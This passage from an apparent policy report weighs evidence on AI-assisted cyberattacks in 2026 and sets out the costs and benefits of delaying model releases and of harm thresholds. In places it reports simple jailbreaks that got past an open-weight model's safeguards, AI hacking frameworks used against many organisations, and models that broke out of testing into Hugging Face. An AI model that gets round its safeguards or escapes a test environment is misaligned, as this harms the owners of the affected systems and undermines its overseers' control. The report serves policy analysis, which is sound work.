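Google found this system because its operator had left the server exposed to the internet. Investigators learn most about careless attackers, so they may miss more advanced systems run by careful ones. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it promoted its own AI defence product alongside the report. But the same analysts had reported in the previous quarter that they had seen no fully autonomous attacks, which makes their later finding more credible.

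### What governments reported

On 24 November the NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, wrote that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used AI hacking frameworks. Some of these attacks led to intrusions and disrupted the victims' work, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Those attacks therefore count as field-level harm, although the NCSC did not give the number of victims or the cost.

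The NCSC noted that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents used tools already available to a typical attacker. It still said the frameworks provided "an uplift in capability". The frameworks were faster than people working without them, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. This is volume uplift, since an attacker can try many more targets without better exploits.

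A Chinese-linked group used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. CrowdStrike, a US security company, calls the group Vapor Panda.

The FBI thinks the frameworks also help unskilled people. On 13 November it warned about one called ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August against targets including banks, governments and technology companies. The FBI said ARTEX let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once (ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026)). This fits RAND's finding that an agent could solve hacking challenges with very simple instructions.

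Interest in ARTEX grew quickly. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that researchers scanning the internet found fewer than 10 new installations a week in August but between 900 and 1,300 a week after early October. These figures count installations, not attacks. Many of the installations belonged to security researchers and testers, and the researchers counted an installation twice if it moved to another server.

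Victims and security teams may also notice AI-driven attacks more easily than other attacks. The frameworks are noisy, so a company that would have missed a quiet human intruder might detect an AI agent. Detected attacks could therefore rise faster than actual attacks. Publicity about AI may prompt more victims to come forward. These effects could exaggerate the rise since September, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it, because organisations have suffered real intrusions and disruption.

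### Counting published incidents

The security writer Daniel Miessler runs *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks since 2023 in which someone has reported or credibly suspected the use of AI. On 17 November it contained 289 cases.

| Year | Reported cases | Cases in which AI did some of the attacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

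Miessler warns on the site that these are counts of published reports, so they reflect what people noticed and wrote up. If there were 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in each of 2024 and 2026, but people published reports on 2.7% of them in 2024 and 17.7% in 2026, the list would show the same increase, from 27 to 177.

The published share has probably grown, because more companies now look for AI use and more journalists want to write about it. Miessler (2026) wrote in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that he had built the site over the previous few weeks. He therefore compiled the earlier years afterwards, when some reports may have been harder to find.

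The list also gives very different events equal weight, so a failed phone call and a major theft would each count as one case. It includes network intrusions, a romance scam that used AI images of Brad Pitt, and several attempts to impersonate executives with cloned voices. Of the 289 cases, 201 each rely on a single independent publisher, often a company that sells AI or security products.

The change in the kind of attack is harder to explain by publicity. AI did at least some of the attacking in 79 of the 177 cases from 2026 (45%), up from none of the 27 cases from 2024. Security companies would have been eager to publish such a case in 2024 but apparently had none, which suggests that these attacks were rare then and have become more common since.

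For release rules, it matters which model the attackers used. The sources for 170 of the 289 cases don't name one, so in most cases nobody can tell from the list whether restricting a particular model would have made a difference.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The theft shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI was responsible for an attack, even when the victim investigates quickly and publishes its findings.

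A day later, security specialists told reporters there was no sign the attackers had used AI (The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026)). But on 3 November, Binance said the attackers had tricked an employee with a fake job interview, infected his computer, and used one of the company's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' machines. Nine days after that, they had used stolen credentials to start the theft (The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026)).

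Within five days, the theft went from having no known connection with AI to being known as an AI-assisted attack. Anyone counting AI-related incidents on 30 October would have left it out and reported total losses $6.3 billion lower.

The attackers used AI, but it may not have been decisive. The security executive Ori Segal said the fake recruiter, the infected software, the reused credentials and the excessive permissions all worked without a language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. The attackers had been working on the theft since June. Without the AI tool, they might have found another way to reach the engineers' machines, though they might also have been caught first, since Binance had blocked 57 other suspected North Korean attacks during the year.

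The AI tool also belonged to the victim. Binance had already installed it, so limiting who could use a new frontier model would not have kept the tool from the attackers. Better controls on what the tool could do inside the company might have helped. An accurate record of the case would list AI as one step in the attack, without attributing the whole loss to AI uplift.

The FBI blamed the Binance attack on North Korea, which denied involvement (Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026)). Outside security companies were still due to review Binance's findings, according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*. Their reviews might change the account again.

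### Losses, ransomware and exploited flaws

Statistics that cover all attacks are useful because they don't depend on knowing which attacks used AI. If AI had greatly increased harm, total losses and break-ins should eventually rise, even if victims didn't know how the attackers worked. The table combines results from the British government's survey of businesses, reported in ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*, with Google's counts of zero-days and the NCSC's figures. The NCSC's earlier figures come from HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*.

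| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| UK businesses that had a breach or attack | 43% in 2024–25 | 43% in 2025–26 |
| UK businesses that had a ransomware attack | 3% in 2024–25 | 1% in 2025–26 |
| Incidents the NCSC helped with | 429 in the year to August 2025 | 337 in the year to August 2026 |
| Nationally significant incidents in the UK | 204 in the year to August 2025 | 80 in the year to August 2026 |
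| Zero-days exploited each month | 8 on average in 2025 | 11 on average in 2026, then 22 in August |

The British figures show no increase in harm before September 2026. The survey is especially useful because it asks ordinary businesses, including those that never reported an attack to the authorities, but it misses attacks that businesses didn't notice. The fall in nationally significant incidents is so steep that a change in how the NCSC classifies them could be part of the reason. The previous year's figure may also have been unusually high, since there were only 89 such incidents the year before that.

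Neither source covers the autumn. The NCSC's year ended on 31 August, just before the rise it described in November. Both sources are therefore consistent with that rise, and the next survey and annual review will be a better test of it.

Google did find that disclosures of software flaws and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August. If both grew at about the same rate, the share of disclosed flaws with an exploit hardly changed. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, and each flaw they disclose gives attackers another one to try to exploit. Some of the extra exploits could therefore be a side effect of better defensive research.

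The number of zero-days exploited each month rose only slightly until August, when it jumped to 22. If attackers exploited new ones independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, a month with at least 22 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The real odds are higher because one group may exploit several flaws in a single campaign. One month of data is not enough to tell whether the rate has risen permanently or whether AI found the flaws.

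Information about the speed of attacks in 2026 is patchy. One important measure is the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack. In October, researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. Amazon reported attacks as early as 17 October, four days before the maintainers released a fix, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Hackening*. A single case is weak evidence of the usual interval, and the attackers may have found the flaw without AI.

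CrowdStrike measures how long intruders take to get from the first machine they control to others. The average fell to 29 minutes in 2025, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor (*AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026)). CrowdStrike also found 89% more AI-enabled attacks. The time measure is more reliable than the attack count because CrowdStrike doesn't have to decide whether the attackers used AI. But it doesn't show why intruders got faster, and it covers only the year before the most capable models came out.

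Total losses for 2026 will not be available until the year is over, and even then one event could distort them. The Binance theft equaled about 30% of all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, so a worldwide total that included it could rise even if losses from nearly every other kind of cybercrime fell. The total would also depend on whether it included the roughly $2.85 billion in stolen assets that Binance said it had frozen or intercepted.

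Some harm linked to AI has nothing to do with uplift, so it would not appear in a trial that measured how much better people hack with AI. In 2026, Mandiant dealt with several cases in which criminals broke into companies' cloud accounts to use or resell their access to AI models. The worst cases cost the victims up to $1 million each. After the PHP fix, people also posted hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work, and volunteers and security staff had to check them. Google thought AI had probably written many of them.

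### How to isolate AI's effect

There may be hardly any attackers left who don't use AI, which would make it hard to compare them with those who do. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every attacker now probably uses AI in some way. Any who still avoid it probably differ from the rest in skill, money or aims, which would make the comparison misleading.

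Researchers could instead compare attacks that AI agents help with a lot and attacks that they barely help with. AI agents are good at searching the internet for exposed systems, for instance, but of little use to an employee who steals files. In an invented example, a group of hospitals had 100 intrusions through exposed systems and 50 thefts by employees in the year before the agents spread, and 180 intrusions and 60 thefts in the year after. Employee thefts rose by 20%. If intrusions had also risen by 20%, there would have been 120, so the estimated effect of AI is 60 extra intrusions.

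This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if both kinds of incident would have grown at the same rate without AI. That would be doubtful in autumn 2026, because the PHP flaws exposed many websites at once. Researchers could test the assumption by checking whether both kinds grew at the same rate in earlier years.

Sudden changes in access offer another way to measure how much models help attackers. For example, if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been helping attackers much, some kinds of attack should have dropped during the June shutdown and recovered afterwards. The effect would probably be too small to see, because the models had only just come out and attackers could switch to others. But this is the right sort of comparison for a release rule, because it measures what attackers gain from one model when they still have all the others.

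Decoy systems would help researchers detect attacks that otherwise go unnoticed. Security researchers already put fake servers online to see who attacks them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use such a server, so even a quiet intruder is easy to spot. If researchers kept the same decoys, with the same weaknesses, running for several years, they could measure how often attackers tried to get in, how often they succeeded and how fast they moved, but not how much a real victim would have lost.

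Governments would need better incident reports to find out whether AI makes attacks more harmful. A useful report would state how the attackers got in, what evidence there was that they used AI, which model they used, if known, and how much the attack cost. Victims of attacks without AI would have to answer the same questions. A database that contains only AI incidents, like Miessler's, can show what attackers do with AI but not whether they cause more harm than they would have without it.

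### Which sceptical claims still hold

Evidence from the autumn has weakened the claim that AI's hacking skills had not carried over to real attacks. The claim was reasonable in May, when practitioners told Reuters that officials were overreacting, and in June Saxe could still point to the lack of a surge in successful attacks. The NCSC has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, some of which led to intrusions. This is the kind of evidence Saxe thought was missing, though it does not yet prove a surge in successful attacks overall.

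The campaign against more than 200 organisations shows that agents can now do some of a skilled attacker's work. This also weakens the argument that a shortage of skilled people will keep the number of attacks down. Attackers still need people to launder money and negotiate ransoms, which may be one reason why more attacks have not clearly led to higher losses.

Saxe's argument that attackers rarely need new exploits has held up well. The NCSC examined a year of incidents and found none in which AI had made a new class of attack possible, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that AI had not found new attack paths, and that its advantage was speed and persistence (Wilson, *What happened in Black October?*).

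This is less reassuring than it seemed in June. Many organisations have had weak passwords or forgotten systems for years without being attacked, perhaps only because no attacker had taken the time to look. The NCSC warned that agents could now find in minutes a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years, so an organisation's risk can rise a great deal even if attackers learn nothing new. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

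Sceptics can still say that nobody has shown a large increase in total damage. Wilson agreed in November after reviewing October's attacks, though he thought unskilled hackers could now do serious harm. The best British figures were flat or falling, but they end in the summer, so they can't show whether damage has increased since September, when AI-assisted attacks became more common.

The records also do not show that releasing a particular frontier model caused the autumn attacks. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to free frameworks combined with either cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Supporters of release rules can use this evidence to argue that capable models help real attackers, but they still have to show that restricting the next model would prevent attacks.

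## What delaying a release achieves and what it costs

Delaying a release can prevent attacks because attackers go without the model for a while, and defenders can use it to fix flaws that attackers would have exploited later. The main real-world example is Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview. It led to many fixes, but by November 2026 open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and attackers had been able to download a model with similar capabilities since August.

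### How a head start helps defenders

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install a fix. Releasing the fix can briefly increase the danger, because attackers can study the change to work out what was wrong. Google found an automated system that did this. In early November, attackers were exploiting a flaw in some versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

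A head start also helps only if attackers would have found the same flaws. If a program has thousands of flaws and each side finds different ones, fixing a few hundred barely slows attackers. There is some evidence that separate searches find the same flaws. OpenSSH's developers have seen several cases where AI tools found a flaw and another researcher later found it independently. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

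Most flaws never lead to a known attack. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, about 200 were on CISA's list of exploited flaws. That list misses attacks nobody noticed, and better tools might let attackers exploit more flaws. Even so, counting fixes greatly exaggerates the number of attacks prevented.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the clearest success. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its announcement that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. The two searches may have differed in size, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* notes that its engineers used other AI models too. Mozilla was well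 placed to use a head start because it employs people to fix its own code and most copies of Firefox update automatically.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not report how many flaws its partners had fixed, but some partners were clearly releasing more patches. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025, but its total does not separate out the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

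The records are better for open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws that all its Claude models have found in it, and Openwall (2026) preserved some of the figures from May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

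Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, clearing the 4,458 reports still unpatched in November would take nearly four years. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported, and the average presumably leaves out the rest.

Some of the reports were wrong, which makes maintainers look slower than they are. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, often because maintainers had asked for everything. If half of the unchecked reports were mistaken, maintainers had still patched only about 18% of the real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity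 Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Volunteers have to spend time on mistaken reports too, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck compared the dashboard with a more detailed ledger that Anthropic also publishes. In November the ledger listed 217 fixed flaws and the dashboard listed 629. Anthropic had updated the ledger only occasionally, so it may be out of date. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) also found that Claude overrated the danger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

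Companies that own their code can patch it much faster than open-source maintainers patch theirs. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November, though the flaws in the businesses' code may have been easier to fix. The difference suggests that staff and control over the code affect the number of fixes more than exclusive access to the best model does.

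### How long the head start lasts

A limited release gives defenders an advantage until attackers get an equally capable model. Open-weight models matter most here, because their developers cannot monitor users or withdraw access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compares the release dates of the best open models with those of earlier closed models that performed about as well. The gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

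The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which released the stronger GLM-5.3 in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. The Straits Times reports NIST's shorter estimate of the lag in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

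| Source | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, individual hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 |
| NIST, cyber capabilities | GLM-5.3 | about 4 |
| Barry, index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The gap between open and closed models depends on the task. In a November test by the Israeli firm A Security, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding flaws planted in web applications (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*). The test did not include Anthropic's models. Open models do worse on long attacks. NIST found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step attack on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack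 in one of ten attempts.

Anthropic had worried most about exploit writing. In July, Drew Dennison of Semgrep said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at this. GLM-5.3 was then released, and in Anthropic's tests it built working exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts.

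On this skill, the head start lasted less than five months from Mythos Preview's announcement in April. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in that time, but most open-source projects had barely started on theirs. An open model that catches up may also be cheaper, which would let attackers try more targets with the same money. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

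Limiting access might itself lengthen the lead. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If rivals do train on a stronger model's answers in this way, a limited release makes those answers harder to collect. Developers can also improve without distillation, so a longer restriction would not necessarily produce an equally long lead.

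### If the rules leave out open-weight models

People briefed on the White House framework said it did not cover open-weight models. If so, it can delay a closed American model but not a comparable open model, whose release ends the defenders' advantage. Suppose the government persuades a company to hold back a closed model for a year, and a comparable open model appears after five months. For the remaining seven months, customers go without a useful product, and the delay does little to hinder attackers because they can use the open model.

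The 30-day government review, which comes before other trusted partners get the model, could also waste part of a short lead over open models. If open models are four months behind, the review takes up a quarter of that lead, and software companies cannot use the model to fix anything during the review. The government could avoid this loss by reviewing the model while partners use it.

Leaving out open models omits the form of release that may expose the public most. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm expected from ordinary public access by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through its developer's servers, below 1 for limited access, and possibly above 1 for open weights, because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards. The exact values are assumptions, but the order seems right.

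Extending a US release rule to open models would not solve the whole problem, because US officials cannot make a Chinese company wait. Z.ai voluntarily delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing. A US rule would mainly affect American developers. It would also disadvantage defenders, who can run open-weight models on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone or risking that a developer or government will switch the models off remotely. The US can test foreign models quickly once they are public and warn defenders, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3 in September.

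### Harm before release

Some harm begins while a model is still in testing, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Keeping a model from the public does nothing to prevent this kind of incident.

A longer delay could make such incidents more likely if the developer spends the extra months running more tests or using the model internally. Compulsory tests before release carry the same risk, especially because evaluators often want versions with fewer safeguards. Testers need to cut test systems off from the internet, limit the passwords and tools that agents can reach, and have someone ready to stop a run. Developers should also report escapes promptly, because the owner of a hacked system may not know that an AI model was responsible.

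These incidents weaken the idea that a model is safe as long as its developer controls it. They do not show that public release would be safer, because a released model can cause the same accidents with many more people using it.

### What limited access costs

The first drawback of a delay is for defenders who are not selected for early access. Project Glasswing started with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. A hospital outside the programme still benefits when a partner fixes software that the hospital uses. But it cannot use the model to look for weak passwords or forgotten servers on its own network, which were the kinds of weakness attackers mostly used in the autumn. It can use a public model instead, so its loss is the difference in capability between the two models.

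In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier rejects the common view that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and he criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would let outsiders check. Anthropic says that publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. This secrecy is reasonable for individual flaws, but it leaves the company as the main judge of whether its own restriction works.

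Limited access also gives a few companies more power, because they decide who can defend themselves with the best tools. OpenAI keeps its strongest defensive features for members of its own programme, Daybreak Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic and its partners hold records of thousands of unfixed flaws, and anyone who stole those records could exploit the flaws before defenders fix them.

Customers also lose the use of the model for work unrelated to the risk. In the June shutdown, they lost access to Fable 5 because of a concern about its cyber skills, although it was a general-purpose model that people used for writing, analysis and programming. A developer can limit this loss by releasing the model and restricting only those skills, as Anthropic did when it first launched Fable 5. The safeguards will raise some false alarms, and attackers may get past them.

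When the government chooses which customers get a model first, it could show favouritism, and companies that want access may hesitate to criticise officials. In June, some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before everyone else, with no public standard for who qualified. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce these problems, but appeals take time and the head start may last only a few months.

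### A break-even calculation

A delay is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the losses it causes. Knowing how much cybercrime already costs helps in estimating that harm. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the worldwide total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals' direct losses account for about $200 billion, businesses' losses and response costs for another $200 billion, and extra spending on defence for $100 billion.

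*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) draws mainly on a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, both scaled up to the whole world, and on figures for security spending. Surveys catch losses that victims never report to the police. The FBI, which relies on victims' reports, recorded only $16.6 billion in 2024. But scaling up from two rich countries is uncertain, and the total leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations.

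The most a delay can cost per month and still be worthwhile is:

yearly damage × rise caused by the release × share of that rise the delay averts ÷ 12

If releasing a model would increase annual damage of $500 billion by 1%, the added damage would be $5 billion a year, or about $417 million a month. If a delay averts half of that added damage, it is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $208 million a month. The 1% and the half are illustrative assumptions. The next table changes one input at a time.

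| Input | Low value | High value | Break-even cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly damage | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $42 million to $417 million |
| Rise caused by the release | 0.1% | 10% | $21 million to $2.1 billion |
| Share averted by the delay | 5% | 90% | $21 million to $375 million |

The benefit of delaying a release is uncertain mainly because nobody has measured how much a single model adds to real cybercrime losses. Plausible values for that increase span a hundredfold range, compared with tenfold for total yearly damage. A better estimate of global cybercrime would therefore do little to settle whether to delay a particular model.

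Whether releasing a model raises or lowers total damage is disputed. If attackers' use of the model would raise damage by 1% but defenders' use would lower it by 0.6%, the net rise is 0.4%, and the break-even cost of a delay falls to $83 million a month. If Joshua Saxe is right that defenders gain more than attackers, a release lowers total damage, and a delay is harmful even if it has no other drawbacks. A limited release can then be better than a full delay, since some defenders get the model while most attackers do not.

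A delay can also stop being worthwhile just because it averts a smaller share of the damage. Suppose it averts half the extra damage until a comparable open-weight model appears, and only 5% afterwards. The break-even cost then drops from $208 million a month to $21 million, so a restriction that was worthwhile in April might not be in September. Fixes made during the delay strengthen the case for it, because they keep preventing attacks after the model is released. If four months of work by defenders cut the next year's $5 billion of extra damage by a tenth, that would save another $500 million, or $125 million for each month of delay.

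The cost depends largely on the type of restriction. If a delay keeps an entire model from a million workers, the cost reaches the $208 million limit when each of them loses $208 worth of use a month. If the developer restricts only the hacking abilities, and 20,000 security workers lose them, each could lose more than $10,000 a month before the cost exceeded the benefit. Restricting only those abilities is therefore much easier to justify, provided the safeguards avert about as much of the harm as a full delay would.

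At the original values, the 18-day June shutdown would have been worth at most about $123 million. Anthropic's tests suggested that other models could already do what had alarmed officials. If the shutdown therefore averted only 5% of the extra harm, that maximum falls to about $12 million for all the customers of both models.

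## How uplift evidence could set a threshold

Lawmakers have to choose where a restriction begins, even without a measurement of how much damage one model adds. They can base the threshold on compute, capability, uplift or expected harm. They want to prevent harm, but compute is far easier to measure before a launch.

### What each kind of threshold can catch

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need, and so can tell whether a rule with a compute threshold will apply. California's SB 53 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both use 10²⁶ operations. The EU and Anthropic's June proposal use 10²⁵.

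Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a strong reason not to rely on compute alone in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability. If lawmakers count operations as Kaplan does, a 10²⁶ threshold misses some of the year's most capable models. Outsiders would have had trouble noticing that these models fell below the threshold, because public estimates of their compute were usually too high.

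California cannot easily change its compute threshold. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators narrowed the bill to exclude models below the threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. A state department now recommends changes each year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

A capability threshold is closer to the danger, and researchers can check it without recruiting participants. But a model's skill does not show how much its users gain. In their study of attack plans, Gupta and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave expert-level instructions for kinds of attack in which they confirmed no meaningful uplift. A model could therefore cross a capability threshold without crossing an uplift threshold.

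An uplift threshold needs a number and a comparison, and most companies leave out at least one of them. Magic, which develops AI for programming, is an exception. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Magic's definition, part of which covers a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Applying that definition would require knowing what such an attacker spends now.

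An expected-harm threshold also accounts for how many people attack and what their victims lose. A regulator can use it to compare a small gain for thousands of criminals with a large gain for one government. But it depends on the quantities that experts find hardest to estimate.

### The companies' cyber thresholds

Companies set their own thresholds and can change them at any time. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find of 12 developers' safety frameworks through the end of July 2026. The table gives the cyber thresholds of three of these developers and the date of each one's newest version in that collection.

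| Company | Cyber threshold | Comparison | Newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | None stated | April 2025 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Builds working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | None stated | April 2025 |
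| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI | April 2026 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | None since February 2026 | None | July 2026 |

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do without comparing it to anything else, so a model that crosses one stays above it even after free models can do the same things. OpenAI already regards GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, the framework's highest level, so the framework could not distinguish them from much more dangerous successors.

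Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold by comparing a model with a world without generative AI. When the company decides whether to release a model that has crossed the threshold, it also considers which other models are public. If they are as capable and have weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind regards its own release as adding little risk. This is reasonable for one release, but if every company reasons this way, each can use the others' models to justify its own release, and none accounts for the harm the models cause together.

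In April, Google DeepMind added lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for cyber. For cyber, it already has an "alert threshold" that flags a model approaching the main threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the main one, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

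Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to describe worrying cyber abilities, but it stated that the exact threshold was unclear. Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026. It still has some cyber criteria in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53. The framework sorts cyber risk into tiers and sets out how Anthropic assesses and reduces risks from cyber offence.

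Anthropic revised those tiers in March. The company says its July revision changed only a threshold for automated research and some terminology, but readers cannot check this because it has withdrawn the three earlier versions. Zhu found that, across eight revisions by six companies, the developers' summaries did not clearly identify 64% of the important changes and did not hint at 30%. In a slightly larger set of revisions, 75% of the important changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. AI models did much of the classification and no second person repeated it, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a law that enforces companies' own thresholds should at least require the companies to list every change.

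A developer with a formal threshold also does not always make the stricter decision. Anterola and colleagues compare two release decisions from April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and released it with extra safeguards and a programme for vetted users. Mythos Preview did at least as well on AISI's range, and Anthropic withheld it from the public even though Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

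### How to calculate expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum threshold that outsiders could check. They translate the companies' different definitions into dollars of added harm a year. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

yearly harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

The harm AI adds can be estimated as the difference between the expected harm from cyberattacks with AI and without it. One such calculation starts from the estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year and divides that among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, the assumptions are 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed, and an average cost of $4 million per successful attack, which gives $100 billion a year.

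They then estimate what public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add. In the ransomware example, they assume 10% more attempts, or 5,000. They use the newer version's 60% success rate on AISI's range and keep the average loss at $4 million. The extra attempts would cost victims $12 billion (5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million). The next table groups their ten kinds of attack into four categories.

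| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without the model | Harm the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Payment fraud by email, and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Elite attacks, including those on suppliers and critical infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
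| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The last step is to apply the exposure factor, which they set at 1 for ordinary public access and 2 for open weights. Safety filters reduce it to between 0.45 and 0.6. With vetted access, it ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass identity checks, to 0.09 for state hackers, who could pose as a legitimate company. The added harm is then $135.8 billion for open weights, $39.3 billion with filters and $0.32 billion with vetted access.

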